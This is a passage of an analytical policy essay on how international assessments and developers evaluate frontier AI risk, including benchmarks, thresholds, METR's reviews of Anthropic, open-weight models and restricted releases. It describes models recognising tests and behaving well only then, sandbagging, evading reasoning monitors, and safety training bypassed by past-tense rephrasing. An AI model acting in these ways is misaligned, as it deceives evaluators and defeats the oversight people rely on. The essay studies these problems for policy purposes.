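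Each version fairly summarizes the one before, but together they turn a doubt about whether one model had crossed one company's threshold into a statement about several models and real weapons.

The same sentence says that the companies added safeguards, and the writers relied on the companies' own accounts for this too. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for some users from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap covered 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The Safety Report came out during that period, and its writers had no practical way to find out that the filters were off.

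In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed biotechnology among the fields that novices might misuse, along with fraud, disinformation and three others, but readers cannot trace that statement back to a test.

Summaries have to be short, and a minister who wants to know the test conditions can check the full chapter or the company's document. Problems arise when people quote the summary as if it were the test result.

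### The evaluation gap

The *evaluation gap* is the difference between how a model performs in tests and in real use. Bengio and colleagues find that tests often seem to overstate how useful a model is in practice. But tests can also miss dangers, so lowering every score would not correct for the gap.

Memorisation is one cause of inflated test scores. Developers train models on much of the public web, which includes many published tests. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in a 100-question test by itself, but has memorised the answers to 20 questions that appeared in its training data. It will score 68%, because it will get those 20 right and solve 60% of the other 80. Testers increasingly keep their questions private for this reason, although that makes it harder for outsiders to check the quality of the questions.

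Tests also become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. Two models that score 95% and 97% on a 200-question test differ by four answers, which could easily be luck. Scores on harder replacement tests also rise quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be difficult for AI, the top score went from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The UK AI Security Institute had the same problem when Mythos Preview completed all of the institute's longest cyber tasks.

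Many test tasks are simpler than real ones. A benchmark question usually contains everything needed to answer it, while real users leave things out, change their minds and ask follow-up questions. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of models retrained to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. In another study, of more than 300,000 real interactions with doctors and patients, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

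Testers can't think of everything that users will try. Researchers got past some models' safety training simply by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

Sometimes a test measures the wrong thing. If developers score a model on how often it refuses to discuss suicide, a model that refuses every time will look perfectly safe, even though it fails everyone who needed help. Ryan reports that Anthropic uses this example to argue that refusal rates alone are a poor measure of safety.

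More realistic tests would help, but the UN Panel notes that simulated environments cost more to build than knowledge quizzes and that few organisations have invested enough in them.

### What a pass means when a model recognises the test

Both bodies report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, according to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This weakens a common argument for releasing a model:

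1. The model did nothing seriously harmful in tests.
2. The model behaves in real use as it does in tests.
3. Therefore the model is unlikely to do anything seriously harmful in real use.

Testing assumes that a product behaves the same way during a test as it does in use. People seldom state this premise because it is obvious for most products. A bridge, for example, holds the same weight whether or not an engineer is watching. Volkswagen's diesel cars were an exception because the company had installed software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. The inspectors' measurements were accurate, but only for how the cars behaved during a test.

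An invented example shows how much difference it can make whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Before the test, the testers think there is a 10% chance that the model would do serious harm in some real situations. If a dangerous model doesn't realise it is being tested, the test catches it 95% of the time. A safe model always passes. Under these conditions, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 0.6%.

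Now suppose a dangerous model would recognise the test four times in five and behave well whenever it did. It would pass 81% of the time, and a pass would lower the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 8%. The testers would see the same result in both cases. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the model would probably recognise those too.

If a model breaks into a forbidden server during a test, it can break into servers, whether or not it believed it was being tested. A model's recognition that it is being tested therefore mostly weakens the evidence from tests it passes.

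The problem extends to tests of ability. A model might deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous biology, a behaviour called *sandbagging* that researchers have observed in experiments. The UN Panel points out that a person could instruct a model to do this, so the model needn't have a goal of its own.

Recognising a test isn't evidence that a model has bad intentions. An honest cashier can know where the camera is and still behave the same way out of its sight. But testers who see only good behaviour can't easily tell an honest model from one that behaves well only when it knows it is being tested.

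Assessors can also look for evidence beyond test results, but all of it has drawbacks. A model's written reasoning may reveal what it is planning, but only if the reasoning is faithful and people can read it. OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of this reasoning. Researchers can also train a second program to judge from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest, but outside evaluators of closed models usually lack the access this requires. Developers can watch what models do after release, when there is no test to recognise, but by then a failure may hurt someone. Nobody can do this reliably for open-weight models running on other people's computers.

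### Thresholds that developers set themselves

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or withhold a model. Developers set out these thresholds in documents usually called Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The documents differ in which risks they cover, how they define thresholds, and what the company will do when a model reaches one.

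In July 2026, the UN Panel found that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceeded their thresholds. But developers still chose the thresholds themselves, without standardised tests or external verification, so two companies could both truthfully report that a model was below their "high" level and mean different things.

A model that reaches a threshold can still be released. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement. The company released the model with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet.

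A decision that a model is *below* a threshold can be even harder to interpret. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.2 to teams working on a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Across the exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged that the model hadn't reached its second biology threshold. The same newsletter writer, thezvi, agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but complained that nobody outside the company knew what numbers would have changed it.

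Some companies judge a new model by its *marginal risk*, the amount it adds to the risk from models and technologies that already exist. This makes sense for a single decision, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But risk can build up over a series of releases that each add only a little. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5%, the total rises by about 63%.

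Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for two dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that outsiders mainly have to trust the company, since it can change its whole framework at any time.

The developers can reasonably argue that they know their models best, and that a threshold shouldn't be fixed permanently because one that looked sensible in 2024 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. An external standard might also be premature. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment benchmarks just mean that training taught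 the models to game them.

This is a good argument for revising thresholds, but a weak one for letting the developer alone decide whether a model has crossed them. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to read an ambiguous result favourably. A threshold that a company sets for itself is still useful if outsiders can see the evidence and disagree.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* argues that catastrophic harm from its models is unlikely. The part about misalignment in high-stakes settings makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low in February to low. One limitation it listed was that its models might recognise tests more often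 than it believed.

METR, a non-profit evaluator, published its assessment of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

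The reason for agreeing that a model is safe matters as much as the agreement. If the model is safe because its developer trained it well, a more capable model with similar training may be safe too, but if it is safe only because it can't do much damage, the conclusion becomes less secure with each improvement. The *Risk Report* covered the period up to 15 July, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about three weeks after METR's review came out.

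The review was also fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could question the company's reasoning but not rerun its tests. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An international body that read only the public version would have had too favourable a picture of that monitoring.

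METR had much better access for its next review, which was about AI systems that automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence for this conclusion, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose that redactions had affected its findings, but readers couldn't check the findings themselves.

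Critics argue that an evaluator can't be much of a check on a company whose cooperation it depends on. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to models. Unlike a bank, which can't refuse its examiners, Anthropic could stop inviting METR.

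METR's record so far is good evidence against the suspicion that it tells companies what they want to hear. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But the record doesn't solve the problem of access, because it shows how one company behaved after agreeing to scrutiny and is little evidence of how developers that haven't agreed would behave.

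Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the science isn't yet advanced enough to support the auditing people are discussing. Auditors need claims they can verify or falsify, and companies don't yet make claims about risk in any standard form. She wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that other researchers can argue about what would count as safe.

### How much authority the assessments have

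Both international assessment teams have less access than METR did. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they release. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent scientists can't build their own to check a company's results. The UN Panel contrasts AI with medicines and aircraft, which independent third parties rigorously assess.

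The assessments don't necessarily just repeat what companies want governments to hear. Companies have disclosed failed safeguards and dangerous capabilities, and these admissions are more credible than their reassurances because they are usually embarrassing. Warnings about a model's power are a partial exception, since they can also serve as advertising. Representatives of 18 companies and people from about 30 civil society organisations commented on the 2026 Safety Report, but its writers decided what to change. The report also marks many sources from AI companies with an asterisk, so readers can see where a finding depends on them.

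Evidence in this field also ages quickly. The 2026 Safety Report covers research published before December 2025, so even its newest evidence is now about a year old. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become 3.3 to 8 times as long in a year, and a figure that was right at the cut-off would now be far too low.

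A cut-off is unavoidable, because more than 100 experts can't review a text that changes every week. Two months from cut-off to publication is quick for a document of this size. Both bodies also publish shorter updates, and the UN Panel calls its report a snapshot that will need revision. The bigger risk is that officials will keep quoting a February finding in November without giving its date.

The UN Panel's "broad consensus" doesn't bind any member to every point in its report. The report's disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning that it wasn't unanimous. Suppose the report had ten findings, four of the 40 members rejected each one, and no member rejected more than one. Each finding would have 90% support, even though every member rejected one of them. Readers can't tell whether the disagreement was spread out like this or concentrated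 on one important finding, such as the risk of losing control of AI agents.

Requiring all 40 members to accept every sentence could easily be worse than the Panel's loose consensus. Any one member could remove a warning or a benefit, and the report would probably contain little that governments didn't already know. The Panel could keep its loose consensus and still say which findings its members disputed. Its mandate already includes documenting scientific disagreements.

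Yoshua Bengio, who is well known for warning about catastrophic risks from AI, has a leading role in both bodies. If the same warning appears in both reports, a government may mistake it for the conclusion of two independent groups.

However, Bengio can't write the findings alone. He shares the chair of the UN Panel with Maria Ressa, and its members come from countries as far apart politically as the United States, China, Russia and Iran. He has more power over the Safety Report, because he has ultimate responsibility for it. But its contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers known for arguing that people exaggerate what AI can do. The Safety Report is also less alarming than a campaigner would have made it. In February, it stated plainly that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. Readers can fairly count the two reports as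 less than two independent opinions, but nothing in their content suggests that Bengio dictated them.

Government support is incomplete too. The United States backed neither the 2026 Safety Report nor the appointment of the UN Panel's members. About 61% of the UN's 193 members voted for the appointments, and 72 countries cast no vote. Small delegations miss many votes, so absence doesn't necessarily mean opposition. Countries that abstain don't always reject the science either. Ukraine abstained, but it had a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel that same month.

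The American position matters most because of where the models come from. According to the UN Panel, US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. The United States also has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters. Its government could do more than any other to get international scientists better evidence.

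A government's refusal to sign doesn't make a finding less true, and American companies and academics still contributed to the Safety Report. But the assessments lose influence over the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

### How the climate panel states confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, gives its authors fixed terms for uncertainty. When they can estimate a probability, "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects both the strength of the evidence and how much experts agree.

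Neither AI assessment ties its words to numbers like this. Bengio and colleagues write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", which could mean a 60% chance or a 95% chance. They also say progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030. The UN Panel warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which is compatible with almost any probability above zero.

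The Safety Report describes the evidence in words. It distinguishes risks with robust empirical evidence from those whose evidence comes from laboratory studies, modelling or theory, and its sections on individual risks list the gaps in the evidence. It uses scenarios and forecasts to discuss the future. The UN Panel's report has a shorter list of evidence gaps near the end.

Assessors of AI risk have good reason not to attach probabilities to their findings as the IPCC does. Climate scientists have long temperature records and many models to compare, while the largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices had nine successes in total. A precise probability of an AI-assisted pandemic would therefore imply more evidence than assessors have.

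However, the IPCC's confidence scale doesn't need probabilities, and it would suit AI fairly well. The Safety Report could state high confidence that frontier models find serious software flaws, because many groups have confirmed the flaws, and low confidence about how much the models help a novice make a biological weapon. Its executive summary describes both in similar language, so readers have to read the chapters to learn how different the evidence is.

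## How risks are weighed against benefits

Even if a government knows how dangerous a model is, it still has to decide how much benefit it would give up by restricting the model. Both bodies describe AI's benefits as well as its risks, but neither calculates a net balance.

Bengio and colleagues write that governments asked for the Safety Report so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of the risks. This principle of proportionality leaves out the downsides of a measure. If two safeguards halve the same risk, but one delays a model by a week and the other keeps it out of every hospital, knowing the risk's severity and likelihood isn't enough to choose between them.

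The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promises a "balanced" analysis in its report but doesn't state this principle. It defines "balanced" as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This describes how the members read the evidence, so a balanced report could still conclude that AI does more harm than good.

Assessors have good reasons not to combine benefits and harms into a single total. Suppose AI tutors slightly improve the marks of a million pupils, and an app that makes sexual deepfakes harms 500 girls. Nobody knows how to measure marks and abuse on the same scale, and a positive total would not help the girls. The Panel also notes that the benefits of general-purpose AI depend on policies and institutions, so the total would differ from country to country.

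Reducing risks doesn't always mean giving up benefits. Bengio and colleagues argue that misuse and malfunctions erode trust and slow adoption. A hospital that has lost patient records through an AI assistant will probably be reluctant to try another.

### The evidence for benefits

The best evidence of benefits from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes mostly from *task-specific* systems, which developers build for one job. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The Panel reports that this screening, combined with an existing care network that made sure patients got treatment, saved the sight of thousands. The number of people screened is probably more reliable than the number whose sight was saved, because the two studies the Panel cites appear from their titles to be about how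 well such systems detect the disease and how they work in clinics.

An AI assistant in one country's national health app was 93% accurate when first diagnosing patients, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. That is 70 errors per 1,000 patients instead of 150. In 12 countries, early-warning systems have triggered cash payments and other help before a food crisis fully developed, and families skipped fewer meals and sold fewer possessions. The Panel presents this as a benefit of AI, though much of the improvement presumably came from the money.

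The evidence on general-purpose AI is more mixed. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better at mathematics practice than those without AI, and those with a version that gave hints and step-by-step guidance did 127% better. But students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed in a later assessment. The version with hints reduced this problem.

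Other studies found that people did well-defined writing, coding and consulting work faster or better with AI. It is unclear how large these gains will be across the economy. In conservative forecasts, AI raises productivity by less than 1% over ten years, while in others it makes the economy 5% to 7% larger over the same period.

Restricting frontier models would leave many of these benefits intact. The Indian clinics don't need a model that can break into a company's network, so their patients' sight shouldn't count against restricting one. A fair comparison includes only the benefits that a particular measure would take away, such as finding software flaws that defenders could have fixed with the restricted model's help.

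Still, the benefits of general-purpose AI may be larger than the studies show. Over a billion people use chatbots every week, and the benefits of that use are much harder to measure than whether a scan shows disease. Assessments should not count these benefits as zero just because they are hard to measure.

### The evidence dilemma

The argument behind the evidence dilemma, which both bodies describe, runs as follows:

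1. AI capabilities change faster than researchers can gather evidence about their effects.
2. A government that acts before the evidence arrives may choose a measure that fails or does harm.
3. A government that waits may let serious harm happen first, and some of that harm may be permanent.
4. Therefore a government risks a serious mistake whether it acts or waits.

One objection to the first premise is that most effects depend on how widely people use AI, and use spreads more slowly than capabilities improve. Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often takes another three to five years to reach wide use, because of regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training. Researchers can study it during that time. The objection is strong for effects on jobs or hospitals but weak for crime, because criminals don't need regulatory approval.

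Some rules use the computing power that went into training a model to decide how carefully its developer must manage risks. Developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions, so a threshold based only on training computing power may miss capable models.

A government can act early without taking drastic measures, for example by requiring companies to report serious incidents or disclose how they test models. Such requirements cost fairly little and produce some of the missing evidence. China, the European Union and the United States have all called for or begun measures of this kind. These measures make the dilemma less severe but don't remove it, because incidents can be reported only after they happen.

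The third premise can justify too much if nobody has to show that the harm is plausible. It is also one-sided, because waiting for a useful technology can do permanent harm too. If a rule delays an eye-screening tool by a year, some patients who could have kept their sight will go blind.

Governments have more than the two options the conclusion suggests. They can also pass a rule that applies only when a model reaches a certain level of ability, or one that expires after two years unless renewed. The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". However, a conditional rule works only if testers can tell when a model has met the condition, which is harder when models recognise tests.

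### Acting now or waiting a year

An example with invented numbers shows when it is better to wait. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. Dangerous models would do 40 units of harm a year. A rule would prevent all of that harm, but would also remove 10 units of benefits a year. After one year, research will show whether the models are dangerous. The government is planning for five years.

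Adopting the rule now costs 10 units in the first year. If the models turn out to be dangerous, the rule stays in place for four more years and costs another 40 units. Otherwise, it ends after the first year. With a 20% chance that the models are dangerous, the expected cost is 10 plus 20% of 40, or 18 units.

If it waits, there is a 20% chance of 40 units of harm in the first year, followed by the same four years under the rule, for a total loss of 80 units. The expected loss is 20% of 80, or 16 units, so waiting is slightly better.

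The answer changes if the harm or the rule is irreversible:

| | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| The government can stop the harm later and lift the rule | 18 | 16 |
| It can't stop the harm once it has begun | 18 | 40 |
| It can't lift the rule once it has adopted it | 50 | 16 |
| It can do neither | 50 | 40 |

In the second row, the models might be open-weight, so a rule would have no effect after their release. Waiting then carries a 20% chance of five years of harm, or 200 units. In the third row, companies that profit from the rule might lobby successfully to keep it, so the government pays 10 units a year for five years even if the models are safe.

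Irreversible harm also lowers the probability of danger at which a government should act. In the first row, acting now is better only if that probability is above 25%, compared with about 6% in the second. But the last row shows that irreversible harm isn't always enough to justify acting, because a permanent rule can do more harm than it prevents. Governments can reduce that harm by making early rules easy to lift.

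The example assumes that the research will settle the question within a year. If it takes three years, waiting exposes people to two more years of possible harm. If nobody does the research, the government gains nothing by waiting.

### Four scenarios to 2030

The cost of waiting also depends on how fast AI improves. For the 2026 Safety Report, the OECD developed four scenarios, each with a historical comparison:

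| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | What could bring it about | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Larger training runs stop paying off, or investment falls sharply | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that handle longer tasks but struggle to learn new skills | Existing methods bring smaller gains, and energy, data and hardware run short | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
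| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that do many professional tasks that take people a month | Computing power and data keep growing, and new algorithms overcome current limits | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals by themselves | AI does more and more of the work of developing AI | DNA sequencing, which improved ever faster from 2000 to 2020 |

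Bengio and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible and don't say which is most likely. They cite a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that six years of AI progress would soon be compressed into two. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among people with strong records in general forecasting.

The OECD's first scenario already needs revising because it assumes that progress halts after 2025. In November 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours, so if progress stopped now, models would still be more capable than the OECD described.

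The third scenario might arrive early. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow from 27 hours to about 160 hours (a working month) in roughly 10 to 18 months, well before 2030. But the time horizon assumes only a 50% success rate, and an expert collaborator that failed half the time wouldn't be much use.

Governments don't know which of the four scenarios they are in. A strict, permanent rule would be most wasteful if progress stalled, while a year's delay would be most dangerous if progress accelerated. Measures that would be worthwhile in all four scenarios, such as better incident reporting, are therefore easier to justify than measures that depend on one forecast.

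### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are both useful and dangerous largely because anyone can download and change them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) identifies five properties that distinguish them from closed models. More people have access to them, users can customise them more freely and run them on their own computers, and the developer can neither withdraw them nor easily monitor how people use them.

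The first three properties bring most of the benefits. Users can keep control of their sensitive data and adapt an open-weight model to a minority language that a large developer has little reason to support. The UN Panel mentions models that people in poorer countries have adapted to predict crop yields and read medical images.

Open release also benefits researchers. Some safety research requires access to a model's parameters, and scientists can't repeat an old experiment if the model no longer exists, which is a regular problem with closed models because companies retire them. Open release also lets outsiders look for flaws that the developer missed, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Kapoor and colleagues add that parameters alone don't reveal the training data, which researchers need to trace the sources of a model's biases.

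The same freedom lets malicious users remove a model's safeguards, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI rates an open-weight developer's ability to prevent misuse as "almost none". The developer can publish a corrected version of a flawed model but can't make anyone install it. Websites that host models can remove the flawed version, which will stop some casual users but not someone who has already saved a copy.

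Developers have to do most of their safety work before release. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as adding defences afterwards, though it may also remove useful knowledge. Developers can also release a model to gradually larger groups, giving testers a chance to find problems while the release can still be stopped.

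Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, though they say that even then it depends on how much risk the decision-maker will accept. This is the closest either assessment comes to a net judgement. They don't say whether the benefits outweigh the risk when a model is capable enough to be dangerous.

### Marginal risk

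One response to concerns about open-weight models is that criminals already have other tools. Kapoor and colleagues base a method on this argument, defining the *marginal risk* of open models as the extent to which they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search. Uplift describes what one person can do with a model, while marginal risk also depends on how many people would misuse it and how well others can defend themselves.

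Their framework has six steps, according to the summary in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). Here they are applied to an invented case, an open model that could write messages to defraud a bank's customers:

1. Specify the threat. Criminals use the model to trick customers into revealing their passwords.
2. Assess the risk without open models. Criminals already write such messages by hand or with closed chatbots.
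3. Assess the existing defences. Email providers filter suspicious messages, and the bank checks unusual transfers.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The important question is whether criminals steal more money, not whether their messages read better.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. The bank might only need to check more transfers.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

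Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies didn't clearly assess marginal risk. Researchers had often disagreed because they were examining different steps of the risk assessment. For example, two researchers may both be right if one shows that a model writes convincing fraudulent messages and the other shows that banks block most fraud.

However, marginal risk changes quickly. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited automated searches for software flaws as an example of low marginal risk, because defenders had coped with earlier tools of that kind. That example is out of date because models can now break into protected test networks by themselves. Kapoor and colleagues had expected the risk to change as models and defences improved.

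The result also depends heavily on the comparison used. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives a gap of 6 to 12 months, citing work from 2024 and 2025. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months for cyber abilities.

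To judge how much risk an open-weight model adds, assessors should compare it with what attackers can actually get from closed models. Suppose a closed model can write working exploits in January, and an open-weight model can do the same in July. If the closed model's developer blocks most harmful requests and bans people who persist, many attackers will first get that ability in July, even though it has existed for six months. A shorter gap between the two models also gives defenders less time to prepare.

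OpenAI used this kind of comparison before it released its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company gave more weight than usual to how much the models would add to existing dangers, because it could do little after release. OpenAI compared versions it had retrained for harmful tasks with rival open-weight models it hadn't retrained. This probably made its models look more dangerous relative to their rivals than they were, which is a safer error than making them look less dangerous.

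The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would require the most intensive testing for models more capable than the best closed models, and only simplified checks for those well below that level. This concentrates testing where new abilities are the greatest concern. But because closed models keep improving, an open-weight model that matched the best of them from 2025 would now be well behind, even though three companies thought their 2025 models needed extra safeguards against biological misuse. Its developer might test it lightly and release the same ability without safeguards.

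### Restricted release

Developers can also limit a closed model to selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The partner organisations benefited most, but everyone who installed the resulting fixes benefited too. Organisations that ran their own unusual or outdated software benefited least, because no partner was likely to check it.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave trusted organisations Mythos 5, a version without the same safeguards. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

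The government was reportedly reacting to a discovery by Amazon, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards that let the model search for software flaws. In one case the model also showed how to exploit a flaw, according to a column by the law firm Steptoe.

Anthropic replied that the marginal risk was low because the weakness was "narrow" and Fable gave attackers no more help than other public models. If so, the order did little to stop attackers and deprived defenders of a useful tool. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and a weakness that looks narrow at first may lead to others.

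Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. As written, the order would have barred a Canadian hospital's security team but not an American criminal, though in practice both lost access.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic had built a new filter, which the Commerce Department's AI laboratory tested. The company also agreed to look for security flaws in its models, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. However, The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported Anthropic's warning that the new safeguards would probably flag more harmless requests during programmers' routine coding.

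In a similar case on 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It accepted this as a short-term step but didn't want it to become the norm. Both companies asked for a more standard procedure. Kahn (2026) called American AI policy "still a mess" in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*.

A more predictable procedure would help companies and their customers, but it wouldn't give other countries a say in the decision. A foreign bank that used Fable to check its software lost access to the model for 19 days because of a decision it couldn't influence. A downloaded open-weight model would have kept working, so the episode gave foreign customers a reason to prefer such models, whose safeguards are easier to remove.

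Restrictions on American models also do not limit models from other countries. The Center for AI Safety reported around the same time that the Chinese security company 360 had announced a tool with cyber abilities equal to those of Mythos.

### Precaution, resilience and access

People who favour precaution argue that developers shouldn't release a dangerous model and plan to fix the problems later, because some can't be fixed. They don't need to be confident that a disaster will happen to justify acting, and in the worked example a 7% chance of irreversible harm was enough. They can also argue that companies have too little reason to be careful unless someone makes them, because a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on strangers. Even Anthropic called in June for an "option to slow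 or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

Opponents of precaution can answer that restrictions also cause harm. If only a few companies and governments may use the best models, they gain power over everyone else, and defenders outside the group remain exposed. Precaution is easiest to justify when a measure is narrow and temporary and the harm it prevents would be permanent.

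Others would put *resilience* first, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that resilience is a better response to uncertainty than trying to restrict access to capabilities. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change before they can make good use of it. The UN Panel also compares AI to electricity, which reached factories decades before productivity clearly rose, because owners had to redesign the factories around electric motors.

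The best argument for resilience is that defenders don't need to know which model an attacker will use. If a hospital keeps offline backups, it can restore its records after an attack that used an American model, a stolen one or no AI at all. The backups will be useful even if AI progress stalls. Bengio and colleagues divide such measures into those that resist a shock, absorb it, help people recover, or adapt society to the next one. For a cyberattack, these could be stronger logins, networks that can isolate infected machines, backups, and incident reports that others can learn from.

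But Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well most of these measures work against AI risks. The measures can also fail because of weak points elsewhere. For example, after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were delayed because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail.

Resilience is also hard to fund because its benefits are spread so widely that nobody has much reason to pay for it. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting societal systems came to at most £4 million, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience, but the amount meant for resilience isn't clear from the pledge.

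The argument from slow adoption is also weaker for security than for the economy. A factory has to reorganise before it benefits from AI, but a criminal group may need only an account and a few hours. Some disasters would also be too large to absorb, so resilience is a good main strategy for fraud and most cyberattacks but can't be the only protection against a pandemic.

For many poorer countries, the more pressing problem is getting access to useful AI. In some countries, more than half of people use AI, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. These countries can suffer AI-enabled attacks without having the best defensive models, and US or EU rules can cut off tools that their hospitals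 use.

This is a strong objection to policies that treat slower access as harmless, but it doesn't show that faster access is enough. A quarter of the world's population is offline, and the Indian eye-screening programme saved people's sight partly because patients could get treatment afterwards. A country without clinics to refer patients to would gain much less from the same software.

### The Bridgetown call

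Governments discussed these concerns at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados hosted on 23 November 2026. At its close, Guterres called on UN member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. "We need a common foundation for AI safety," he said, according to the news agency dpa-AFX.

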